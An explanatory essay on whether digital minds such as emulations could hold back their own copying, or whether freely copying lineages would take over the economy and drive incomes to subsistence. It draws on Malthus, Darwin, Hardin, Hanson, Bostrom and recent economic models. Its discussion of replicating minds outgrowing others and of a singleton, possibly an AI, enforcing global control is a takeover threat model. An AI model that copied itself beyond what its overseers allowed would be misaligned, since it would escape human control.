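# Can digital minds limit their own copying, or will those that copy freely take over?

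## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be an artificial intelligence or an emulation (often called an upload), which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to act as that person would. No emulation of a person exists. Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) sketches how engineers might make one. They would take a brain apart, record each small unit in it (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells) with its state and connections, and run a model of the whole on a computer. They would not need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how it works. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research when he wrote the paper, and he later became an economist.

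Once a mind is software, anyone with the hardware and the access can copy it. A copy is a running mind that starts from the saved state of another. The two are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so a copy of a contract lawyer (Hanson's example) can take on clients at once. The number of digital minds could therefore grow as fast as factories can build machines to run them, provided someone pays. A mind and all the copies that descend from it form a lineage.

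According to an argument that goes back to the early 1990s, voluntary restraint cannot last among digital minds. Restraint means making fewer copies than one could afford, which slows the lineage's growth. It is voluntary when the lineage's own values sustain it and imposed when others enforce it. Some minds might choose restraint because they prefer a good income for a few copies to a thin one for many. On this argument, though, lineages that copy freely will outgrow the ones that hold back, and incomes will sink to subsistence unless an authority or an agreement that binds the whole world prevents it. Subsistence is the income that just covers the cost of running a mind, chiefly hardware and energy.

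The argument combines two older ones about human beings. The first, from Malthus, is about income. The second is about selection, which changes the make-up of a population because some inherited traits lead to faster growth than others.

### Malthus, Darwin's grandson and Hardin

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English political economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically (it doubles, then doubles again), while the food supply grows only by roughly equal steps, so the population eventually reaches the limit of what the food supply can support. When labourers earn more, more of their children survive and compete for work, which pushes wages back down to about what keeps a family alive. A better plough therefore increases the population without leaving people better fed. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025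 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a historian of Rome calls the logic inescapable if the premises are accepted, but rejects them as history. Farming populations grew slowly enough that a new technique or a plague could arrive before they reached that limit, and birth rates fell as societies became richer and better educated.

Charles Galton Darwin did not think that birth rates could stay low by choice while incomes kept rising, although this pattern looks like a decisive reply to Malthus. Darwin, a theoretical physicist and a grandson of the naturalist, published a book of very long-range forecasts, *The Next Million Years*, in 1952. When a General Osborn criticized its views on population, Darwin (1953) restated the core of his case in the four-page *Comments on General Osborn's Address*. He imagined that biochemists had discovered a cheap contraceptive pill that everyone on Earth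 could use, though no such pill existed yet. People who take the pill will tend to have smaller families than people who refuse it, so there is "a strong premium in favour of refusal".

An advantage of this kind changes a population only if refusal passes from parents to children, and Darwin saw two ways this could happen. One is belief. Followers of a religion that forbids the pill would have the largest families, and most children adopt their parents' religion. The other is instinct. Before contraception, the sexual drive produced children and parental feeling kept them alive, so it hardly mattered whether people wanted children in advance. With contraception, it matters a good deal. People differ greatly in how much they want children, and those who want them most will have the most, so the proportion who strongly want children slowly rises, painlessly and almost unnoticed.

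Darwin acknowledged the argument's limits. He called it "thermodynamic", meaning that it came from general principle rather than experience, and put its timescale at thousands of years. He also said that it would fail if contraception turned out not to shrink families. Much of the writing around it is ugly eugenics; the 1953 piece treats forced contraception for "the feeble-minded" as a small benefit to the race. The argument itself requires that families differ and that children take after their parents, but it does not depend on the eugenics.

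The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Most readers remember the essay for its example of a shared pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. In a separate passage on conscience, Hardin considers an appeal to people to have fewer children for the common good. Some will respond more than others. Those who respond less will have more children, so the next generation will contain a larger fraction of people like them, and the difference will grow with each generation. Hardin therefore called conscience self-eliminating. He quoted Darwin's *Can Man Control His Numbers?* (1960), which gave the two types mock-Latin names and predicted that *Homo progenitivus* might replace *Homo contracipiens*,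 though it could take hundreds of generations.

Hardin used "hereditary" loosely, to cover attitudes passed on by either genes or upbringing. His answer to anyone who doubted that upbringing could pass them on was to ask what education is for, if not that. This is a good reply, but it proves less than he wanted, because education also works on other people's children. If restraint spreads easily from teachers and neighbours, converts from large families can make up for the children that small families never had, and the outcome depends on whether conversion or reproduction is faster. Hardin did not address this. The gap in his reasoning is smaller for digital minds, at least at first, because a copy begins with everything that the original believed and wanted.

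A second complication, which Hardin did recognise, is that birds that lay too many eggs can end up with fewer descendants because they cannot feed the brood. He cited the ornithologist David Lack for the evidence. If every human family had to live on its own resources, Hardin wrote, overbreeding would bring its own punishment and the public would have no reason to interfere. He blamed the welfare state for removing that punishment. Digital minds might well have no welfare state, so each copy might have to earn the rent on its own hardware. Selection would still operate, but it would favour the rate of copying that leaves the most surviving descendants, which need not be the fastest rate a mind could briefly sustain.

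As a remedy, Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. He gave mild examples, such as a city making all-day parking expensive instead of banning it. He also noted that people grumble about compulsory taxes but accept them because they see that voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. Beryl Crowe (1969) replied that Hardin's remedy presupposes common values and a state with the power to enforce them, and doubted that the United States of the late 1960s had either. Crowe thought that active resistance from about a tenth of the population was enough to defeat coercion by a modern state.

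Neither of them dwelt on the neighboring country that never agreed to limits, but Darwin had. According to *Million-Year Prophecy*, Time's article on his 1952 book, he believed that limiting the world's population would take drastic action by a strong world government, and that no such government was likely to last more than a few centuries. Once it weakened, groups that wanted to grow would do so.

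### The step to software

Hundreds of human generations take many thousands of years, and a lot can happen to a society in that time. Digital minds that reproduce by copying can go through as many generations much faster.

Hanson took the step on the last day of 1990, in a message to sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group. He was then at NASA's Ames Research Center. Hanson (1990), in *Down and Out in Nanoland*, divided the future into three ages. In the first, very cheap manufacturing makes nearly everyone rich. In the second, people can upload themselves, and since copies cost little, those who wish to can multiply much faster than total wealth. Some surely will, and average wealth per copy may then drop until most copies live "at the edge of poverty". Hanson spelled out what he meant by poor: a mind with most of its capital tied up in its own physical body, always managing its money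 to avoid bankruptcy, where bankruptcy means erasure. (The third age, in which AI programs compete with human minds, he found very hard to see into.)

Hanson guessed that the fastest way to grow a fortune would be to spend most of it on more minds, so people who declined to copy might "live like kings" but would make up a shrinking part of the economy. For example, a million minds with half a billion simple digging machines would mine an asteroid better than one mind with a billion diggers. He added that people like himself, who wanted a say in the long-term future, might choose to make many copies even though most would be poor. Then he asked the group where the argument went wrong.

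The argument in the message is mostly Malthusian, with very little about natural selection. In it, people copy themselves or don't according to tastes they already have. Hanson added inheritance in his 1994 essay. He accepted that selection should favour large families among ordinary humans too, and mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that had averaged nine children per family for a century. But he thought the process was too slow to matter while technology and the economy changed so fast. With uploads, selection is fast enough to matter, because reproducing is as quick as buying something and values pass from original to copy far more reliably than from parent to child.

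Hanson also argued that even if most uploads were reluctant to copy themselves, a few capable ones who were willing to do so and work for very little could fill one trade after another and pull down wages for everyone in it. He expected selection to favor lineages that spent on copies, skills and even leisure in whatever mix brought the best long-term return. Uploads who were too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground, and so would those who made copies just because they liked having them. He offered readers who didn't want to live that way the prospect of "a rich but marginalized lineage".

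Hanson's essay, the first full statement of the forecast, covers politics only briefly. He argued that a country that banned uploading would only delay the outcome, because without a world government or strong agreements among states, somebody else would go ahead. He thought people might copy in secret even under a world government. He did not call for such a government, and he rather welcomed the future he forecast. He expected total wealth to rise, preferred taxes to bans, and saw no tragedy in the copies' poverty, because their originals had chosen many poorer lives over a single richer one.

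Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, instead used the same forecast to argue for global control in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004), which had circulated as a draft since May 2001. He feared more broadly that minds that gave up play, leisure or perhaps even consciousness for efficiency would displace the minds that kept them. Copying would make this happen quickly. A population of uploads might double in days or less, he wrote, and a welfare programme that guaranteed each of them a minimum income would go bankrupt almost at once.

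Bostrom argued that the rise in living standards over the last two centuries does not refute Malthus. He attributed the rise to slow human reproduction and to most people not wanting as many children as they could support. He regarded the second fact as a temporary mismatch between inherited wishes and a new environment. He expected average income to fall back towards subsistence if reproduction sped up and the mismatch ended. His argument depends on the mismatch being temporary, which for humans is a question about fertility data.

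Hardin had already argued that if only some individuals choose the good life while others pursue growth, the second group prevails. Bostrom's main addition was to apply this reasoning to governments. A local power could regulate the minds inside its borders, but unless its rules happened to maximize output, selection would start again among the powers themselves. Those that cared only about their competitive position would outgrow those that protected other values. A power that saw this coming might drop its protections before any rival overtook it.

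Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could prevent the bad outcome. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent internal and external threats to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would qualify. Bostrom hedged heavily in the 2004 paper, claiming only that there was no strong reason to rule out the bad outcome as the default. He also warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

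### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers numbered their premises. Put in order, they come to something like this:

1. Digital minds differ in how willing they are to copy themselves.
2. Copies inherit that willingness from the mind they start from.
3. Lineages that copy faster therefore gain share, meaning that they make up a growing fraction of all minds and of all wealth.
4. Copying can outpace the growth of the resources that minds need.
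5. When it does, income per mind falls, and it keeps falling until it reaches subsistence.
6. If only some lineages hold back, they do not prevent this. They hand their share to the others.
7. Rivals outgrow any local authority that makes its own members hold back.

Premises 4 and 5 come from Malthus, with computers in place of farmland. Premises 1 to 3 come from Darwin and Hardin. Either group can hold without the other. If every mind were equally keen to copy, incomes could fall without any selection. Selection would still change which minds there were if resources always grew faster than minds could multiply, but nobody would get poorer. The argument needs both groups to show that incomes fall and that holding back from copying cannot prevent this.

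The premises are not equally secure. The first is hard to deny, since a few willing minds are enough and Bostrom seems right that some people alive today would copy themselves freely if they could. The second is stronger for software than for families, though even an exact copy's aims can change later. Such change, whether over time or across generations of copies, is called value drift. The third holds only if "faster" means faster after subtracting the copies that go broke, for the reason Hardin's birds illustrate.

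Premise 6 is ambiguous about what it means to lose. A lineage can lose share, which is its fraction of all minds or wealth, or level, which is the absolute amount it has. If a lineage of 1,000 minds in a world of 10,000 stops copying while everyone else multiplies to 999,000, its share drops from a tenth to a thousandth but its level stays the same. Hanson's kings on their estates are in this position. Bostrom also distinguished the two kinds of loss. He doubted that the restrained could keep their property for ever against stronger neighbours, and he thought the loss of share would be a disaster even if they could, because resources that might have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else.

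The argument has two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that voluntary restraint fails, because lineages that limit their copying out of their own values dwindle to a negligible share and do not keep incomes up for anyone else. This follows from premises 1 to 6. The second is that only global control works, and this conclusion also depends on premise 7.

The first can be true without the second. Suppose a single country makes all the chips on which digital minds run, and sells them only to buyers who accept a limit on copying. Voluntary restraint might be hopeless, but premise 7 would be false, because a local authority would be successfully imposing restraint through its control of the chip supply, without governing anybody else. The second can also be true without the first. Suppose premise 1 fails and every digital mind happens to want few copies. Voluntary restraint then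 lasts as long as they all want few, even if a state that had to force restraint on its members would still lose to a rival that didn't.

The second conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. It leaves open whether global control would succeed, and Darwin, who thought a world government necessary, expected it to break down. It also doesn't require a world government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom counts a world as a singleton if all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values, or if everyone follows one moral code that its followers enforce on each other. By that definition, the world where every mind happens to want few copies might already be a singleton, even without a government.

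## How fast would lineages that copy freely outgrow the rest?

The third premise, that lineages which copy faster gain share, is mostly arithmetic. Take two lineages with steady growth rates r₁ and r₂, after subtracting the copies that go broke. Over a time t, a lineage that grows at rate r multiplies its numbers by e^(rt), where e, about 2.718, is the constant for growth that compounds continuously. Dividing the first lineage's numbers by the second's gives

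N₁(t) / N₂(t) = (N₁(0) / N₂(0)) × e^((r₁ − r₂)t)

This ratio is the odds between the two lineages. Odds of 1 to 99 mean that the first has 1% of their combined minds, and odds of 1 to 1 mean that the two are equal in number. How fast the odds change depends only on the difference between the two growth rates. If a better chip added the same amount to both rates, both lineages would grow faster, but the odds would change as fast as before. The formula holds for any pair of lineages, however many others there are.

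Suppose that 1% of digital minds copy freely and double every month, while the other 99% double once a year. The ratio of free copiers to the rest then grows by eleven-twelfths of a doubling each month, or a factor of about 1.89. It starts at 1 to 99, so it must double 6.6 times before the two groups are equal, which takes a little over seven months. By the end of the year the free copiers make up 95% of all minds.

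The free copiers' growth is hard to notice for much of that time. Their share is 3.5% after two months and doesn't reach 10% until nearly four, but they reach parity only three and a half months after that.

Starting from a much smaller minority delays parity surprisingly little. If one mind in a million copied freely, instead of one in a hundred, parity would come after 22 months, because each tenfold cut in the starting share adds only 3.6 months. So the argument needs only a few minds willing to copy freely. The time to parity depends more on the gap in growth rates. If the rest doubled every two months instead of every twelve, the original 1% would need 13 months.

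### When copies have to be bought

A lineage can double every month only if somebody builds and pays for the computers to run the new copies. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the value of its output covers the cost of making it. If a lineage has to pay for its own hardware, its growth rate therefore depends on how much it earns and how much of that it reinvests.

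Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a simple equation for this in a model of the whole world economy. Total growth equals the fraction of income that people reinvest times the rate of return on investment. For 1995 he had population growing at 1.4% a year and consumption per person at 2.0%, which makes 3.4% in total, and his model split this into a return of 10% and a reinvested fraction of 34%. (The split depends on an assumption about how much of the return investors capture, which he called somewhat arbitrary.)

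The same equation works for a single lineage. If two lineages earn the same return A and reinvest fractions s₁ and s₂ of their income, the ratio of the first's wealth to the second's is multiplied by e^((s₁ − s₂)At) over time t. Suppose a minority with 1% of the wealth reinvests 90% of its income and everybody else reinvests 50%. At a return of 100% a year, the minority matches everybody else's combined wealth in about 11.5 years. At Hanson's 10% it takes about 115 years, and at 5% about 230. These figures assume that income is reinvested continuously. If it were reinvested only once a year, at the end of the year, the 11.5 years would become 19.

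The same saving habits therefore produce a takeover within a career or over many human generations, depending on the rate of return. The amount of growth required is the same at any return, even one that rises and falls along the way. By the time the minority's wealth equals the majority's, the majority is about 310 times as rich as when it started, even though its share has fallen throughout, and the whole economy is about 620 times as large, or a little over nine doublings. In a stagnant economy, differences in saving hardly change anybody's share.

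The equation for wealth has no term for copying, though. A lineage that made no copies but lent its income to pay for other people's copies could have a very high reinvestment rate. If lending paid as well as copying, the lineage would keep its share of wealth even as its share of minds fell sharply. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected a good deal of such lending. A new copy might start out in debt for its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. These loans would also let a poor lineage grow faster than its own savings allowed. Restraint reduces a lineage's share of wealth only if the lineage spends the money it saves by not copying, or invests it at a lower return.

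Lineages can also earn different returns, and a higher return can offset a lower rate of saving. In the example, the majority would grow exactly as fast as the minority if it earned 1.8 times the minority's return on what it reinvested.

### Guesses at the doubling time

Nobody has observed an economy of digital minds, so every published doubling time for one is conjecture, and the figures measure different things. Bostrom's doubling time of "days or less" was for an upload population growing without constraints. He based it on how fast uploads can be copied and did not calculate how quickly anyone could build the hardware.

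Most of the other early figures are for the size of the economy and derive from Hanson's work. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three eras of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. Another increase of that size would bring a doubling time measured in days. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" this might happen within a century. The evidence is weak because three eras contain only two transitions.

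His later figures are slower. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* names human-level machine intelligence as the likely cause of the next jump. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, growth speeds up by 60 to 250 times, and the economy's doubling time falls from about 15 years to between a week and a month. Those numbers don't quite fit together, since speeding up a 15-year doubling time that much gives about three weeks to three months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes a still later post, in which the economy doubles "every few months or faster" after a transition sometime in the next few centuries.

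In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) wrote that emulations might let economies double every few weeks or less. He cited Hanson for this, so it isn't an independent estimate.

Carl Shulman gave his own estimate in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. A leading AI chip cost about $30,000, and he thought it roughly matched a human brain in raw calculations per second, though not in memory. If the chip could do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running. That is a return of about 2,900% a year. At that rate, the minority that reinvests 90% of its income would reach parity in under five months.

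The return could not stay that high for long, partly because more and more workers would compete for the same work. Another reason, according to Shulman, is that chips are priced on the expectation that the factory making them will run for years. TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, so a company trying to pay off its factories within a year would have to charge far more. Shulman thought the gap between the price of a chip and the value of its work was wide enough to cover the increase.

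Shulman then made a similar calculation for energy. In the sunniest places, the best solar panels take about two-thirds of a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If the technology improved roughly another tenfold, he estimated, the energy supply could double every month. The tenfold improvement is conjecture, but he defended it by pointing out that the price of solar panels had fallen from around $1,800 a watt to about $1 over the last 70 years.

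Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that complicated things seem to reproduce slowly. Some bacteria copy themselves within a day, while 4% a year is fast growth for a human population, and an industrial economy has far more kinds of parts than either. Shulman accepted that the pattern was real but attributed much of it to the effort animals spend finding food. He noted that chickens bred for farming and given unlimited feed grow larger than a wild adult in six weeks. Humans also spend years learning, which a copied mind can skip. This answer is reasonable for bodies and minds but weaker for chip factories, where the delay comes from making and installing specialised machines.

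Hanson himself stressed such delays in 1998. Production needs many inputs at once, and the slowest to improve holds back the rest. He wrote that making electricity almost free to generate would do little at first, because most of what customers pay is for delivery. He concluded that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth quickly, though the accumulated effect of all of them might do so by about 2150. Digital minds are a stronger candidate than electricity, since they could supply nearly every kind of skilled labour, but they would still need land, materials and permits. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines, but automating research alone might not be enough.

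Robot growth rates offer a partial check on whether an economy could double every month, since its machinery would have to double about that fast. Forethought's 2025 analysis, *The Industrial Explosion*, suggests that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. With the technology of the time, it estimates that self-replicating robots directed by plentiful AI could double in something like a year. The world's stock of robots had most recently taken six years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that annual production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months in 2025, but from a base of only 16,000. Production of robotic arms, a more established industry, was 570,000 a year and doubling every eight years.

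Monthly doubling is therefore a guess about technology that does not exist, and yearly doubling is easier to defend as a starting point. The difference matters a lot to a human government trying to react. In the example with 90% and 50% reinvestment, parity takes a little over nine doublings of the economy, which is about nine months if the economy doubles monthly, nine years if it doubles yearly, and 140 years at today's 15-year pace.

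This speed might matter less to the minds themselves. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that emulations would typically run fast enough to fit a subjective career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy. If the economy doubled every month, they would experience nine months as nine centuries or more, plenty of time for a lineage to notice that it was losing share and change its habits.

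### Why resources cannot keep up for ever

Even at the slowest of these rates, a population would eventually run out of room. Bostrom noted in a footnote that if a civilisation spread in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, while a population can grow exponentially. He gave the power as t², which is the rate at which the civilisation would gain new space, since the surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius. The total volume it had reached would grow as t³, but exponential growth eventually overtakes both.

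Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of the expansion, the radius doubles and the volume grows 8-fold. Over the same period, a population that grows by 1% a year grows about 21,000-fold. Because the volume grows as t³, its annual growth rate is 3/t, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.3% in year 1,000. A population growing at any constant percentage rate, however small, eventually outgrows it. Better technology could support more minds on the same resources, but a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes room for only ten more doublings, which take about 700 years at 1% a year and ten months if the population doubles every month.

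A population that doubled every month would reach the limits of the solar system's energy before the speed of light constrained it much. According to 80,000 Hours, humanity uses roughly 10¹³ watts, the sunlight that reaches the Earth provides about 20,000 times that, and the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much as that sunlight. Growing from today's energy use to all of it would take 45 doublings. At one a month, that would take less than four years, which is less time than light takes to reach the nearest star.

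This shows that the number of minds can't keep growing at a constant percentage rate, but not that it would reach the limit. Growth has to slow, whether because minds choose to copy less, because somebody stops them, or because they can no longer afford to copy. Bostrom thought that minds would become unable to afford more copies if society put no limits on reproduction.

The limit also restricts how much selection can happen before growth stops. The solar system's resources would run out after about 45 doublings of the free copiers. In the monthly example, they overtake the rest well before then, after about seven. But if the rest grew nine-tenths as fast as the free copiers, the free copiers would need 66 doublings to catch up from 1%. A majority that held back only slightly would therefore still be the majority when growth stopped.

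After that, growth would depend on reaching new stars, and selection through saving would become very slow. However fast the economy grows, it must expand 620-fold before those who reinvest 90% catch up with those who reinvest 50%. If wealth grew in proportion to the volume of a sphere expanding at light speed, and the two groups began competing in year 1,000, the economy would reach that size in about year 8,500.

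### What the equations leave out

A group's share can fall even as its numbers grow. In the monthly example, the lineages that hold back have 50% more minds than they started with when the free copiers draw level. By the end of the year they have twice as many as they started with, but their share is under 5%. The odds equation is the same in this case as in one where their numbers fell, and it doesn't show whether they have lost anything by having a smaller share.

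The equation also assumes that the copying rates stay different. If the gap closed after three months, say because everyone else had started to copy at the same pace, the free copiers' share would stay at about 6%. A gap can last only if something maintains it, which in the argument about digital minds is inheritance.

Free copiers might also lose some of their growth advantage as they become more common. Hanson noted in 1994 that a large family of copies would think too much alike to do well in trades that reward creativity, and that markets need time to absorb new workers. A lineage might earn a great deal from its first thousand contract lawyers but very little from its ten-millionth. If the free copiers' growth rate fell to match everyone else's once they reached a share of, say, 60%, their share would stop rising and the restrained lineages would keep the other 40%.

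Once resources stop growing and the total number of minds is fixed, one lineage can gain only if another shrinks. A gap in growth rates then means that the restrained lineage's numbers are falling as well as its share. It could shrink until it disappeared if every mind had to bid for rented hardware each month and the free copiers could always bid more. But if the restrained lineage owned its machines and power supply outright, and nobody could take them, it could decline to sell. Both growth rates would then be zero and the odds would stop changing.

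## Why would free copying drive incomes down to subsistence?

A lineage that rents its hardware has to earn the rent, and free copying lowers the pay for its work. Hanson illustrated the mechanism in 1994 with an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while the original kept her job, spouse and paintings. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends mainly on what it could earn.

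A copy's hardware rent is the hourly cost of its machine, made up of interest on the loan that bought it, wear and electricity. Suppose the rent is $1 an hour and contract lawyers earn $20. A copy of a lawyer could earn twenty times its rent, so lenders will readily finance it, and the next one too. Each extra copy lowers the wage a little. The original stops copying herself when the wage falls to the least she would accept on a copy's behalf, which might be $4, with $1 for the machine and $3 for whatever makes the copy's life worthwhile.

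Other lawyers may dislike copying and make no copies, but that doesn't protect their wages. If one other upload will let her copies work for $2, she keeps making copies after the first has stopped, and everybody else has to match her wage or leave the trade. Hanson concluded that the wage would quickly fall to near the lowest that any one capable upload accepts, and that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of her. He added in a footnote that this requires enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. By wages he meant pay per contract, not per hour, so a lawyer who drafts twice as fast can undercut the rest and still live better than they do, until somebody equally fast undercuts her.

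The number of copies this takes depends on how steeply the wage falls. If it falls with the square root of the number of workers, a 25-fold increase in workers cuts the wage from $20 to $4, and a 100-fold increase cuts it to $2. After a 400-fold increase, or fewer than nine doublings, the wage is $1 and only covers the rent. If the wage fell with the cube root instead, it would take an 8,000-fold increase, or about thirteen doublings, to fall to $1.

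Wages would make the last part of the fall, from $4 to $1, only if minds accepted almost nothing beyond their running costs. Hanson thought that few of today's people who would make productive uploads would work on those terms, so with typical present-day values wages would stop somewhere above those costs. He expected selection to remove this obstacle. He also expected lenders to speed up the process by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay. Even then, a copy would keep whatever rest it needed to do its work.

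### From one trade to a whole economy

Copying can lower incomes across a whole economy only if something that workers need grows more slowly than the number of workers. If only lawyers multiply 400-fold, contracts get cheap because nobody needs 400 times as many. But if engineers, builders, factories and power stations also multiply 400-fold, so do the lawyers' customers, and lawyers' wages need not fall.

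In a standard textbook formula, capital (buildings, machinery and so on) is what lags. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) applies the formula to an economy where AI can replace human labour perfectly. With capital fixed, the wage is inversely proportional to the combined workforce of humans and AI raised to the power of capital's share of income. The square root in the example therefore corresponds to half of all income going to capital. A more common assumption is one third, which gives a cube root.

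Under the same formula, wages can fall while total wealth rises. In the square-root case, 400 times as many workers produce 20 times as much. Each copy earns a twentieth of the old wage and spends all of it on hardware. Workers get half of the output and the owners of capital get the other half, so the owners become 20 times richer. Output after paying for the hardware is still about ten times what it was.

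Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model in which capital can grow too. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. An ordinary computer raises wages because it makes the people around it more productive (economists call it a complement to labour), while an intelligent machine is a substitute and competes with them.

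At first, running an intelligent machine costs more than paying a person, so nobody builds one. As computers get cheaper, output per person grows, and wages grow with it. This is how Hanson reconciled his forecast with two centuries in which machines mostly raised wages. Once the machine costs no more than the person, investors build as many as are profitable, and human wages fall with the cost of computing.

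That cost includes the computer's loss of value as better ones appear. In Hanson's formula, a computer must earn each year its price times the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. He assumed that prices halve every two years, a rate of about 35% a year. At 5% interest, a $10,000 computer would have to earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later, an equally good computer would cost $5,000 and have to earn only $2,000 a year, and the wage of anyone it could replace would also have halved.

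With figures that Hanson called conservative, world output grows by 4.3% a year before intelligent machines, doubling every 16 years, and by 45% a year after them, doubling every 18 months. His equations imply that the number of machine workers doubles even faster, about every ten months, so output per worker halves every two years even though total output is growing faster than ever before.

That fall in wages would be a catastrophe for a person who needs wages to buy food. It matters much less to a digital mind whose only large expense is renting hardware, because the rent falls as fast as its wage. A mind that can barely pay for its machine this year can still pay for an equivalent one next year.

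The fall in wages depends on Hanson's assumption of diminishing returns to scale. The exponents in his model add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only about 1.7. He chose diminishing returns partly because the model would otherwise produce runaway growth. He also noted that wages would fall along with computer prices unless interest rates rose very rapidly.

### Where the economists disagree

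The main dispute about human wages under full automation concerns this assumption. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in every kind of work. In its thought experiment, duplicating the whole Earth, with every worker, tool and field, would double output and leave wages unchanged. But investors can't duplicate land. If workers and capital multiply on a fixed amount of land, each worker adds less than the one before, as in farming before the Industrial Revolution.

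According to Epoch AI, AI workers might multiply much faster than railways and factories soon after AGI arrives, and wages could crash because there is too little equipment per worker. Faster invention could outweigh this and keep wages rising for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows, wages will depend on how scarce land and energy are. Epoch AI puts the chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to live on at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These probabilities are one analyst's guesses and aren't derived from the formula.

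Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a much better result for workers in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, computers can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Output then rises in proportion to the economy's total computing power, and workers earn the value of the computing power needed to reproduce their work. Adding computers doesn't reduce that value, so wages level off instead of collapsing.

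Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If a small, representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If the economy already uses everyone efficiently, the move can't increase total output, so the work they left must have been worth at least that much.

The argument requires that the people in the zone can get whatever else they need. Restrepo accepts that it breaks down if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone would then have to bid for them against the AI economy. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point to rare earth minerals and note that Restrepo's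 result would require AI to replace materials, space and energy, as well as labour.

Epoch AI and Restrepo mostly agree that wages hold up if every input can grow together, and that more workers eventually push wages down if some necessary input can't grow. The evidence doesn't show how soon that would happen, but a rough calculation suggests it could take a long time. If land and energy receive 5% of all income and everything else multiplies freely, the wage would fall only to about a fifth of its starting level after 45 doublings, which is enough to go from today's energy use to all the energy in the solar system.

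That calculation is too optimistic, though, because the textbook formula lets the energy each worker uses shrink without limit, while a real computer needs some energy to run. Once all the energy was in use and engineers could make computers no more efficient, one more mind could run only if another stopped or slowed down. Minds would bid against each other for power, and the rent would rise until it equaled the wage.

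Researchers also disagree about how much work will remain that only humans can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that automation moves from the simplest to the most complex. Wages may rise forever if human tasks have no upper limit of complexity and automation advances slowly enough, but they collapse if there is a limit and automation reaches it. They could fall even earlier if automation outpaced investment in capital. Hanson's model also allows for either outcome. Human wages can keep rising if people's advantage over computers grows without limit as jobs get harder.

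Wages can also survive for a while if the remaining human work becomes valuable fast enough. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income near full automation is proportional to a measure of the work that still needs people multiplied by a measure of the surrounding economy's productivity. If the first halved while the second tripled, labour income would rise by half.

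Some customers might insist on a human. Hanson's example was the status of being served by a real person, and in his model such jobs let human wages rise with world output. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, expects that smart machines will always complement somebody. He thinks a doctor might become more of a coach and friend to wealthy patients. But these possibilities would do little to raise the wages of digital minds. An emulation can by definition do what its original could, so it leaves no range of harder tasks that only humans can do, and a customer who insists on a human won't hire an emulation.

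### Why copies keep so little in all of these models

Epoch AI and Restrepo disagree about human wages, but on either view a copy that rents its hardware has little left after paying for it. If an hour of machine time earns more than it costs, somebody can profit by running another copy, and this continues until the gap closes. The wage may fall, as the contract lawyer's does, or chips, land or power may become more expensive. If new hardware keeps earning high returns, interest rates may rise instead, because lenders won't accept less than they could earn by buying hardware themselves.

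The clearest case is Restrepo's model, in which a human worker earns and keeps the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work. A digital mind in the same job earns the same wage, but has to rent the computing power it runs on. Even if the wage stays high forever, the copy can be left with nothing after rent.

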